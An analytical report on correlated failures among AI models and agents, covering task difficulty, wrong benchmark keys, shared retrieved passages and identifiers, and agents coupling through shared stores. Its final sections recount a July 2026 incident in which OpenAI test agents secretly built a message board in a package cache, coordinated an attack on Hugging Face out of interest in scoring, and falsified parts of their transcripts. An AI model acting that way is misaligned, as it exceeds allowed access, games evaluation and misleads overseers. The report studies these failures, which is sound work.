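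Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that their own work had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments (though the inputs there may have been chosen to be difficult). They also pointed out that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because many of their joint failures came from different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, that caused failures on the same inputs. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose analysts included one of the critics, later reached the same conclusion about independence. Knight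 and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on that question.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

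### Why uneven difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programs written in complete isolation could fail together. Let $t$ be the difficulty of an input, defined as the probability that a program fails on it when its programmer is chosen at random. For any one input, two programmers who work independently will both produce failing programs with probability $t \times t = t^2$. Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall probability of joint failure is the average of $t^2$ across inputs. By the definition of variance,

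$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = E[t]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

Here $E[t]$ is the average failure rate of a single program, so $E[t]^2$ would be the joint failure rate if two programs failed independently. The variance is the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds this. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that arise in practice are equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard:

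| | Share of inputs | One program fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Hard inputs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All inputs | 1.00 | 0.059 | 0.0251 |

The programs fail together on 2.5% of inputs, compared with the 0.35% (0.059²) expected if their failures were independent. When one program fails, there is about an 85% chance that the input is hard, and the other program's chance of failing rises from 5.9% to 43%. This is the same fork as in the retailer's case, except that the common cause is the input's difficulty instead of the misleading passage.

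The problem can be serious even when the overall failure rate is tiny, because it depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If such programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When some inputs are harder than others, as in the illustration, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

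Adding votes can even increase the failure rate. If most programmers would get an input wrong ($t$ above 0.5), a larger committee is more likely to get it wrong. If the hard inputs in the table had $t = 0.6$, a single program would fail 6.9% of the time and a very large committee would fail 10% of the time. For a language model, a question with a tempting wrong answer is an input of this kind.

### Different methods, different difficulties

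Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let two development methods, A and B, have different difficulties for the same input. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In that case the two programs fail together *less* often than independent ones would.

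For example, suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the 10% of inputs that are hard for method B are different from the 10% that are hard for method A. Each program still fails 5.9% of the time, but both fail on only 0.11% of inputs, about a third of the independent rate. A company that wants one model to check another should therefore look for a pair for which different inputs are hard. It can only establish this by testing both models on the same items.

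Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulties for the Knight and Leveson programs and a negative one for an experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

### Bad questions and wrong answer keys

Some questions are hard for every model because they are defective. A question may be ambiguous, or refer to a picture that the model never received. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case good models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

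A few mistakes in the answer key can produce a large correlation between models' recorded errors. Suppose two models err independently, each on 10% of questions. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions and the grader marks both models wrong on all of those, each model's recorded error rate rises to 14.5%. Both models are marked wrong on 5.95% of questions, instead of the 2.1% expected if the recorded errors were independent. The recorded error correlation is 0.31, even though the models' real errors are independent.

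Estimates of how often the answer key is wrong vary considerably, even for one benchmark. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, supplied the Helm questions in the study by Kim and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% in its labels. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), experts had judged 9 of 373 MMLU questions (2.4%) to be flawed. The errors cluster in a few subjects, such as virology and professional medicine, so the choice of sample may explain part of the gap. If the higher figure is right and two models miss the same 20% of questions, as many as a third of their shared errors could be correct answers marked wrong by the key. That upper limit is high enough to matter for the 60% agreement on Helm.

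These mistakes also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to find suspect labels on seven benchmarks, by looking for questions that stronger models did worse on. Of the 200 most suspect labels, 95% were wrong. Some errors had been copied from older datasets into newer ones, so two benchmarks can repeat the same mistake. The grading software can also be at fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00", which would mark down every model that writes decimals.

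A natural place to look for such defects is among the questions that every model misses. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found 160 questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one right option. But most of the other questions had a valid key, and the models still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

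More recent results suggest a larger role for bad keys, at least in medicine. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models missed 107 medical questions. On 94 unsolved questions, at least eight models agreed on an answer that was not in the key. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as an auditor without seeing the models' answers, objected to the key on 59 of these, and a second reviewer instructed to defend the key also rejected it. But the audit relied on models, which may be misled by the same tempting option as the twelve under test, so clinicians would need to check the 59 before anyone could count them as errors in the key. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), people checked the statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys. The remaining questions were difficult, depended on images, or referred to other questions that the models had not seen.

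### Forecasts and the shared outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on forecasting questions. Events settle these questions, so a wrong answer key cannot explain the correlation. But the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, and this alone makes the errors correlate.

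*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) gives the size of the effect for forecasts that are independent of each other and of the outcome. If the forecasts have variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the outcome has variance $\sigma_y^2$, the errors have correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_y^2}.$$

When half the events happen, the outcome's variance is 0.25. Two forecasters who pick numbers at random with a standard deviation of 0.27 would have an error correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.073) = 0.77, which matches the figure in the study.

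The three models were much better than random, so this comparison is too harsh. Suppose instead that two forecasters give an average probability of 0.7 to events that happen and 0.3 to events that don't, with equal but independent scatter around those averages. Their mean squared error would be about 0.16, close to the three models' 0.16 to 0.18, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.55. The shared outcome could account for much of the 0.77, though probably not all. The usual figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters is also inconclusive, because it comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the study's 568 questions. A better test would compare people and models on the same questions, separately for events that happened and events that did not.

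Another approach is to compare the forecasts themselves. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did this for 113 questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4's were further away but about as accurate. All the models had the same questions, so the task alone can't explain why some were closer than others. It can explain some of the closeness, because good forecasters agree when they respond to the same facts. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) makes this point about financial forecasts, whose correlations of 0.38 to 0.70 reflect shared assets and market conditions as well as any shared habits of the models.

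*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also contains an example of a common cause that looks like influence. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions after the launch (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But people and models were both approaching the truth. Human forecasts also moved towards what eventually happened, and once the analysis allowed for this, the models' separate effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the models may still have had some influence.

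A third part of the study compared how far people and models overestimated the chances of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT existed, the two patterns matched closely (r = 0.87, p = 0.053). For technology questions, both gave probabilities that were about 25 percentage points too high. The study concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. That may be right, but the questions themselves could have misled both, and the comparison again measures both against largely the same outcomes. The correlation is also weak evidence because it rests on only five data points. It later fell to −0.28, and even that change was not statistically significant.

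### Whose difficulty?

The strongest statistical evidence for the task explanation comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), which reanalyzes Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data. The paper points out that whether models agree "more than chance" depends on how chance is defined. It fits a statistical model from *item response theory*, a method used in exam design, in which the probability of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. When the statistical model treated all questions as equally difficult, the language models' errors were strongly correlated. When it allowed difficulty to vary, the correlations became much weaker, and some turned slightly negative.

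The analysis estimates difficulty from the language models' own answers, so it doesn't show that the questions cause most of the correlation and training causes little. If every model learned the same misconception from the web, the questions that test it will be rated difficult, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the effect of training along with the effect of the task. Eckhardt and Lee's $t$ has the same limitation, because it is a failure rate in some population of programmers. Littlewood and colleagues say that an input's difficulty depends on the process that produced the programs. So a high variance in $t$ explains why components fail together, but it doesn't show that the questions would be hard for anyone else.

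Human performance gives an outside measure of how hard a question is, but it is only loosely related to what is hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared the error rates of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions with human ratings of difficulty, and found a rank correlation of 0.34. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) compared the probabilities that the best-performing models gave to the correct answers with difficulty for human candidates, and found correlations of about 0.33 and 0.39 on two medical exams. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 on the set of reading questions where models and people matched best, and weaker ones elsewhere.

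These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that questions are simply hard or easy for everyone. But they don't prove that training data makes the difference, because people and language models differ in much more than what they have read. Noise in the human ratings also lowers any correlation with them.

An experiment could apply Littlewood and Miller's two difficulties to two groups of models that have no training text in common, calculating each question's failure rate separately for each group and using carefully checked answer keys. The two sets of failure rates should be almost perfectly correlated if the task is responsible, while each group should have hard questions of its own if training is responsible. Tieman and Markou found that models with similar writing share more wrong answers, even after an adjustment for wrong options that all models tend to choose. This suggests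 that the correlation would be less than perfect.

Researchers could get a second line of evidence much more easily by editing the questions. They could reword an ambiguous question, replace its tempting option, or ask for the answer in free text. If joint errors disappear after such a change, they came from the way the question was asked. Errors caused by a misconception that models learned in training should persist, and should also appear on other questions about the same fact.

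## The third explanation: the components read the same inputs

Two agents with unrelated training can fail together on an easy question if both receive the same bad document. Besides the question, a deployed system gives its components retrieved passages, a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), record numbers, dates and sometimes a history of earlier events. Any of these can be a common cause, and an engineer can test one by changing it for one agent and keeping everything else the same. The best experiment of this kind concerns identifiers. Retrieved documents probably matter more in practice, but the evidence on them is less direct.

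### How one passage reaches several agents

*Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) describes how a retrieval system prepares documents before any agent sends a query. Software splits the documents into short pieces called *chunks*, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When an agent sends a query, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and a ranking function scores the chunks, often by the angle between their vectors and the query's. The system then copies the few highest-scoring chunks into the agent's context.

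In a basic system, this score doesn't depend on which agent is asking or on whether a chunk is true. Suppose agent A asks the retailer's index whether a customer can return opened headphones after 35 days, and agent B asks what refund is due on opened headphones returned on day 35. The two queries mean nearly the same thing, so the same chunk will probably rank first for both. If that chunk comes from an outdated policy that allowed returns for 60 days, A accepts the return and B pays the refund. A manager who sees both decisions may mistake the second for an independent check on the first.

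The document responsible can be a tiny part of the corpus. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) examined an index of records that 34 earlier agents had left of their attempts at a set of tasks. Records from 31 of those agents made up 1.4% of the index but 31.8% of what later agents retrieved. The ranking made the retrieved material more varied there, but the same mechanism can return one document to every agent that asks about its subject. A planted document can therefore do a lot of damage if it ranks highly for a few questions, however large the corpus is.

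### One document counted several times

Agreement between two reports is much weaker evidence if they have the same source. In an example from Bara's *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a claim starts at even odds, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both support it. If the reports are independent, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%. If the second report copies the first, the probability rises only to 70%. The reports look the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only their content and accuracy can give the right answer in both.

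*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes this mistake in real incidents involving autonomous agents. The agents were confident that a scorer would read the record of their work, but no scorer was reading it. They had found the claim in a document, and when one agent repeated it, another agreed. The document was only part of the cause, because the agents also influenced each other, but their agreement added no evidence beyond the document.

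Bara also measured how much such double counting can mislead. A small language model read short memos about invented companies and worked out each company's quarterly revenue from three figures in the memo. The total implied by those figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount. Bara combined 16 of the model's reports on each company as if they were independent, and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 92.7% of the time when the reports came from 16 different memos, but 40.0% of the time when they all came from one memo.

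Averaging 32 reports on the same memo gave a variance only 18% lower than that of a single report. Every report contained the memo's own error, and the model also tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. On Bara's estimates, these repeated misreadings account for about 60% of the error that no number of readings could remove. They largely averaged out across different memos, so they depended on both the model and the particular memo. Here, as in the retailer's case, the effects of training and run-time inputs are hard to separate.

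Comparing the wording of reports may not reveal that they share a source. Bara grouped reports with similar explanations. Changing the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of source memos changed it by only 0.04. The test was deliberately harsh, because the style had nothing to do with the source. Still, it suggests that engineers should record which documents each agent received instead of inferring this from what the agents wrote.

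### Experiments on retrieval

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared agents that share one index with otherwise identical agents that each have their own. Bara's study comes closest, but its model received synthetic memos directly, without retrieval. Other studies vary part of the arrangement.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, varied how many of three agents read the same false passage. If only one agent read it and the agents answered separately, the other two could outvote it. A majority vote doesn't give this protection when two or three agents have read the passage, as they would if it came from a shared index. A false passage that was relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages typically lowered it by at most 6. Retrieval systems rank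 passages by relevance, so they tend to deliver false passages for the questions on which those passages do the most harm.

Adding a reviewer doesn't help much if the reviewer reads the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had five analysts read one social media feed. The false conclusions the analysts drew mostly survived both a majority vote and a judge that read the same feed.

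Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with and without a shared index of examples that clinicians had labelled. The models classified messages to a mental health chatbot by risk. Agreement between GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 60.6% without the index to 75.1% with it. But both models became more accurate, with GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rising from 48% to 73%. If the two models had been right independently of each other, the share of messages that both classified correctly would have risen from 37% to 60%. Greater accuracy could therefore account for the whole increase in agreement, so the result is not evidence that the index made the models' *errors* more alike.

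Changing the source of the documents can change the answers. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compared three search services on the same 100 questions. Agents answered 10 questions correctly with all three services, 12 with two, 22 with only one and 56 with none, so half of the 44 questions they got right depended on a single service. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since an agent that runs the same search twice may give different answers.

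Two further results are suggestive. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) ran several solvers on each problem and found that their agreement was a weaker sign of correctness on retrieval tasks (a slope of 0.37) than on reasoning tasks (0.85). We would expect this if solvers often agree because they found the same source, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three personas debated the same evidence, and the correlation between any two personas' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across six datasets, so sharing evidence evidently doesn't determine how similar the errors will be. Because the personas also heard each other's arguments, we can't tell from these figures how much of the correlation came from the evidence.

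A direct test would need two indexes built from separately written documents about the same facts, with errors planted on different facts in each. Researchers could then compare pairs of agents that share an index with pairs that use separate indexes. In the retailer's case, if each agent had its own index, and each index independently returned a misleading passage for 20% of orders, each agent would still err on 20%, but both would err on only 4%, down from 13%. The benefit would disappear if someone had copied the same outdated policy into both indexes.

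### Four calls and one identifier

Ezaki and colleagues ran the kind of experiment for identifiers that is missing for retrieval. They kept the model and the task the same and changed only the identifying line in the prompt. Groups of four calls that could not communicate had a target participation rate of one third. Each group's loss was $(f-1/3)^2$, where $f$ was the fraction that participated. The prompt did not include the group size or an instruction to choose randomly. In most conditions it contained an "agent_id" line with a long number.

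Ezaki and colleagues first tested agents one at a time. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they were using the identifier as a source of randomness. They usually participated if the identifier, divided by its maximum possible value, was less than one third. With random identifiers, this rule produces about the right rate of participation, but it also means that the identifier almost determines the choice. When asked twice with the same identifier, Sol gave the same answer 92% of the time and Gemini 88%, compared with about 50% for independent choices. Some other models favoured a different rule, based on divisibility, and the three models tested without reasoning followed neither rule.

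The groups of four behaved much as these single-agent tests implied. Four independent agents that each participate a third of the time have an expected loss of (1/3 × 2/3) / 4 = 0.056. When each agent had its own random identifier, the loss was 0.041 for Sol and 0.047 for Gemini. When all four had the same identifier, which made about nine in ten groups unanimous, the loss rose to 0.211 for Sol and 0.192 for Gemini, both worse than the 0.111 a group would get if nobody ever participated.

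The variance formula for correlated agents gives a check on these figures. If $p$ is the participation rate and $r$ the correlation between any two members' choices, the expected loss is

$$\left(p-\tfrac13\right)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{4}\,(1+3r).$$

With $p=1/3$, the loss is 0.056 when $r=0$ and 0.222 when $r=1$. The losses with a shared identifier are close to 0.222, and the observed participation rates imply correlations of about 0.90 for Sol and 0.85 for Gemini.

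Identical prompts alone do not explain the result. When Ezaki and colleagues removed the identifier, all four members still received the same prompt, but only 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, against an expected 33%. (Gemini never participated without an identifier, so its groups were always unanimous.) Sol's agents made strongly correlated choices only when the prompt gave them a number from which to derive the same choice.

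### Identifiers that begin with the time

Many systems create identifiers that begin with the time of creation. In another condition, the four members had different identifiers of this type, all created in the same millisecond. At current dates, their leading digits make them about 1/157 of the largest possible value. This is far below one third, so every agent should participate under the rule. Sol's agents did so 95% of the time and Gemini's 93%.

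Ezaki and colleagues split each loss into a part due to the wrong average rate, a part that independent agents would also have, and a part due to correlation.

| Model and identifiers | Loss | Wrong average rate | Independent variation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, private | 0.0411 | 0.0005 | 0.0570 | −0.0164 |
| Sol, shared | 0.2110 | 0.0005 | 0.0571 | 0.1534 |
| Sol, same timestamp | 0.3852 | 0.3745 | 0.0128 | −0.0022 |
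| Gemini, private | 0.0467 | 0.0008 | 0.0517 | −0.0059 |
| Gemini, shared | 0.1925 | 0.0002 | 0.0542 | 0.1381 |
| Gemini, same timestamp | 0.3679 | 0.3510 | 0.0170 | 0.0000 |

The timestamp caused the larger loss, but almost none of it came from correlation. 78% of Sol's groups and 73% of Gemini's were unanimous, about what we would expect from four independent agents with the same high participation rates. An engineer who looked only for correlation would therefore miss the timestamp, as they would miss a misleading passage that is present on every order. Average rates would not reveal the shared identifier either, because participation with it was 36% for Sol and 32% for Gemini, close to the target.

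This is good causal evidence because Ezaki and colleagues fixed their predictions before collecting the group data. From the single-agent tests, they predicted losses of 0.197 and 0.185 for the shared identifier and 0.376 and 0.340 for the timestamps, all close to the results. They were wrong about agents numbered 1 to 4. These numbers are tiny when treated as identifiers, so the rule implies that nearly every agent will participate. But while Sol's agents 1 and 3 almost always participated, agent 2 almost never did. The models evidently treat small whole numbers differently, and the rule doesn't apply to every kind of label.

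### Asking for independence and supplying it

The original prompt did not ask for random choices, so Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent to participate at random with probability 1/3, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with 18% and 40% expected. Sharing the identifier now raised the loss by 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, down from 0.17 for both. When the prompt contained this sentence but no identifier, Sol participated only 3% of the time and Gemini never did. Telling a model to choose randomly seems to help little if it has no random input to base the choice on.

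Giving each agent its own random number between 0 and 1 worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and the smaller GPT-6 Luna participated exactly when the number was below one third. The loss was 0.051 for all three models. Each agent needs its own number because one number shared by the group would presumably make every group unanimous.

The shared field's label also mattered. Changing it from "agent_id" to "record_id" reduced Sol's loss from about 0.21 to 0.149, though 59% of its groups were still unanimous. With the new label, Gemini's agents mostly stopped participating. When the prompt gave each agent its own identifier as well as the shared record number, agents of both models mainly used their own identifiers, and the loss stayed near its level with private identifiers. Adding individual identifiers could be a simple precaution for systems in which several agents must work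 on the same record.

Using models from different suppliers may not help, although Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups. When Sol and the Gemini models saw the same identifier, they made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with an expected 53%. In separate tests, models had to choose customer requests at random for human review, and they chose either predictably or too rarely.

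All of these results come from single decisions on artificial inputs, in groups of four. An agent that uses tools and handles many records might rely less on any one identifier, or it might use the identifier in ways that nobody has measured.

### A shared history

A group of agents may also see the same record of past events. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents decided in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource, and each saw the total demand in the previous five to ten rounds. With four agents and enough capacity for two, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that flipped coins would have overloaded it in 31.25%. The paper attributes this to similar reasoning about the shared history: if demand was low in the last two rounds, all the agents conclude that there is room and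 request a unit in the same round.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because every group of language models saw the shared history, which left no comparison group. The agents may simply have made too many requests. Four *independent* agents, each making a request in 74% of rounds, would overload the resource about 72.5% of the time, and a request rate of 64% would give roughly the 53.8% overload rate seen with smaller models.

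In the groups of larger models, excessive demand must be at least part of the explanation. If these agents had made requests in half of the rounds on average, as the coin-flippers do, total demand would have averaged two units per round. An overload takes at least three requests, so at most two thirds of rounds could have been overloaded, however the requests were timed. The reported rate was 72.5%, so average demand must have exceeded capacity.

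The same study tested groups of three agents whose prompts gave them all the same personality, sharing a resource that could serve only one of them. Cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, agents told that patterns repeat in 81%, and optimists in 89%. The study's measure of diversity implies that the typical correlation between two agents' choices in these groups was about 0.06 to 0.14 in size, no larger than in its control group of coin-flippers. The shared prompt therefore seems to have acted mainly like the shared timestamp, by changing how often every agent made a request. But correlation is hard to detect among agents that make requests in nearly every round, so some synchronisation remains possible. It is most likely among the agents told that patterns repeat, since their prompt encouraged them to extrapolate from the history they all saw.

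Researchers could test for synchronisation by showing each agent a history from a different run of the same game. If a common history synchronises the agents, the overloads should become rarer even if each agent makes requests as often as before. But the test would also remove a channel between the agents. The history in this game consists of their own past choices, so one agent's request raises the total that the others see in the next round. A document store that agents can write to is also a channel between them. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an honest agent that accepts a fabricated claim can publish an article supporting it, which may then appear in another agent's search results.

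## The fourth explanation: the components influence one another

Some researchers, including Christoph Riedl, look for coupling between agents in statistics of group behaviour, but the clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which agents could write to a store. The experiment changed only whose entries each agent could see, and kept the model, prompts and type of task the same.

### Two halves of one answer

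Abrahamsson and colleagues ran groups of four copies of one model and gave each copy a short arithmetic task. Two of the four tasks were halves of a single problem. In one run, one copy had to find $C_A$, the sum of the digits of 659838, and another had to find $C_B$, the sum of the digits of 861298. Both had to report $C_A$ times $C_B$, which is 39 × 34 = 1,326. Neither had the other's number, so neither could reach the answer alone. In other runs the answer was a sum instead of a product. The other two copies had problems they could solve alone.

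At each step, an agent could list the entries in a store, read one, write one or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as "attached to this workspace" and intended for saving intermediate work. It didn't mention other agents, and the entries didn't include authors' names. The prompt also told each agent to check its workspace again before submitting.

In this run, all four agents first checked the store and found it empty. The two with linked tasks saved their halves as $C_A$ and $C_B$, checked again, and found the other name mentioned in their tasks. Each then read the missing value and submitted 1,326.

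The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A second researcher in the same group had rebuilt the whole system from a written protocol, without access to the original. Both researchers ran every version. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the original system and the second from the rebuilt one.

| Version (50 runs in each system) | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both linked agents were right |
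|---|---|---|
| Shared store, told to recheck | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Private stores, told to recheck | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shared store, not told to recheck | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The prompts and commands were identical for the shared and private stores, so the agents couldn't tell which they had. A common cause can't explain the difference between those two rows, because the model, the wording and the kind of task were the same in both. The zeros follow almost directly from the design, since an agent without its partner's half could only guess. The 49 and 47 are more informative because they show that agents that knew of no partner used a partner's work nearly every time it was available.

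More surprisingly, the last row shows that removing the words "check your workspace again before submitting" almost eliminated the coupling. Every linked agent still looked in the store once, at the start, when it was empty. But none looked again after their partner had written something, whereas 99 of 100 linked agents in the original system and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one did so with the instruction. Agents without the instruction also saved their own halves less often. A search of these prompts for instructions to collaborate would have found nothing, even though the coupling depended on an ordinary sentence about checking one's work.

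The effect varied widely between models. In the original system's main study, agents read each other's entries in all 40 valid runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5, and in none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The difference came mostly from whether the agents saved anything. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, the linked Gemini agents found them and got the right answer in every run. Agents that seem independent may therefore just have had nothing to read, and they could become coupled if they shared a store with a model that takes notes. Nobody has tested this, because every group consisted of copies of one model.

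The two systems sometimes gave different results. With GPT-5.4 mini, removing the instruction to recheck reduced the number of runs with cross-agent reads from 33 to 11 out of 50 in the original system, but had no visible effect in the rebuilt one. The rebuilt system had lost many of its GPT-5.4 mini runs because the model's replies broke the required format.

### When two agents choose the same name

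The same run also contains a false positive. The two agents with separate problems each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answer as "eighth_term", so the second entry overwrote the first. When the first agent went back to its saved answer, it found 77 instead of 52. In the log, this counts as one agent reading another's work, though neither was looking for the other's. The first agent recognised that 77 was wrong and submitted 52.

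This case involves both a common cause and a coupling. The agents probably chose the same name because they were copies of one model with similar tasks. The overwriting then changed what one of them read, which is a causal link but not coordination in any useful sense.

Such collisions can account for most of an apparent effect. In a version with reworded prompts, GPT-5 nano seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs, although its agents never listed the store's contents. In 61 of the 76 cross-agent reads, an agent had returned to a name it had used itself and found another agent's value there. The names were mostly generic, such as "calc" and "temp". When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only reads of names the reader had not written to, 2 of the 17 runs still seemed to show coordination.

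Even in the genuine cases, the agents may not have been trying to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's linked agents saved their halves in all 50 runs whether or not another agent could see the store, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves. The task also gave both agents the names $C_A$ and $C_B$, and this common cause made the coupling easier by helping the notes reach the right agent.

### A message board nobody built

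The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved far more agents and is harder to interpret. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and roughly 1,200 of them were on the message board. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by creating directories in the shared package cache, where other agents could read the directory names.

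About 95% of these agents ran on one internal research model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their tasks came from one benchmark, many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents all had access to the same cache. We should expect such agents to try many of the same things independently, and they did. Agents had already used the cache for messages in June. OpenAI told the investigators that it switched to a new cache on 6 July, which erased those messages, but agents in the new test had started another board by 8 July. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board founded the one that became the main board, so the idea of a message board evidently didn't have to spread from one agent to another.

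The activity on the board is much harder to explain without influence. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, then saw what the readers reasoned and did next. Agents asked each other for specific details and received answers. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances at their task because others asked them to for the good of the group. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do this.

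The history of the board's mailboxes includes both independent invention and copying. On 9 July one agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, and METR believes it did so independently. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected a third mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention to use, and created its own. The mailboxes' creation times alone could not have shown which one was copied. The agents could also get this wrong. The founder of the main board apparently thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same moment, but its own message had prompted them.

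Both kinds of cause also seem to have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents established on the board took part, and participation climbed steeply once one agent had confirmed a way in. AI analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in how the test would be scored and 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour. The first motive came from the agents' common situation and the second from other agents. The investigators did not check these classifications closely.

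That caution applies to much of the report. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and copies of it had taken part in the incident. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information.

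None of this casts much doubt on the conclusion that messages changed what agents did, because the replies and the reasoning of the agents that read them support it directly. But we don't know how large the effect was, because nobody reran the test with separate caches to see how much of the joint behaviour would have occurred anyway. METR also reports that, according to one researcher, the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If so, training may have made them more likely to act on messages.

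### The same comparison on a small scale

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, compared groups of five copies of a model, with and without a message board. Each copy had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function on only eight inputs. In some groups, the prompt mentioned a message board but didn't tell the copies to use it or say who else could use it. A perfect score was 1, and always predicting the average output scored 0.5.

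Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.11, while most of the 13 models gained little or nothing. This comparison is less well controlled than the one between shared and private stores, because adding the board also changed the prompt and the agents' tools.

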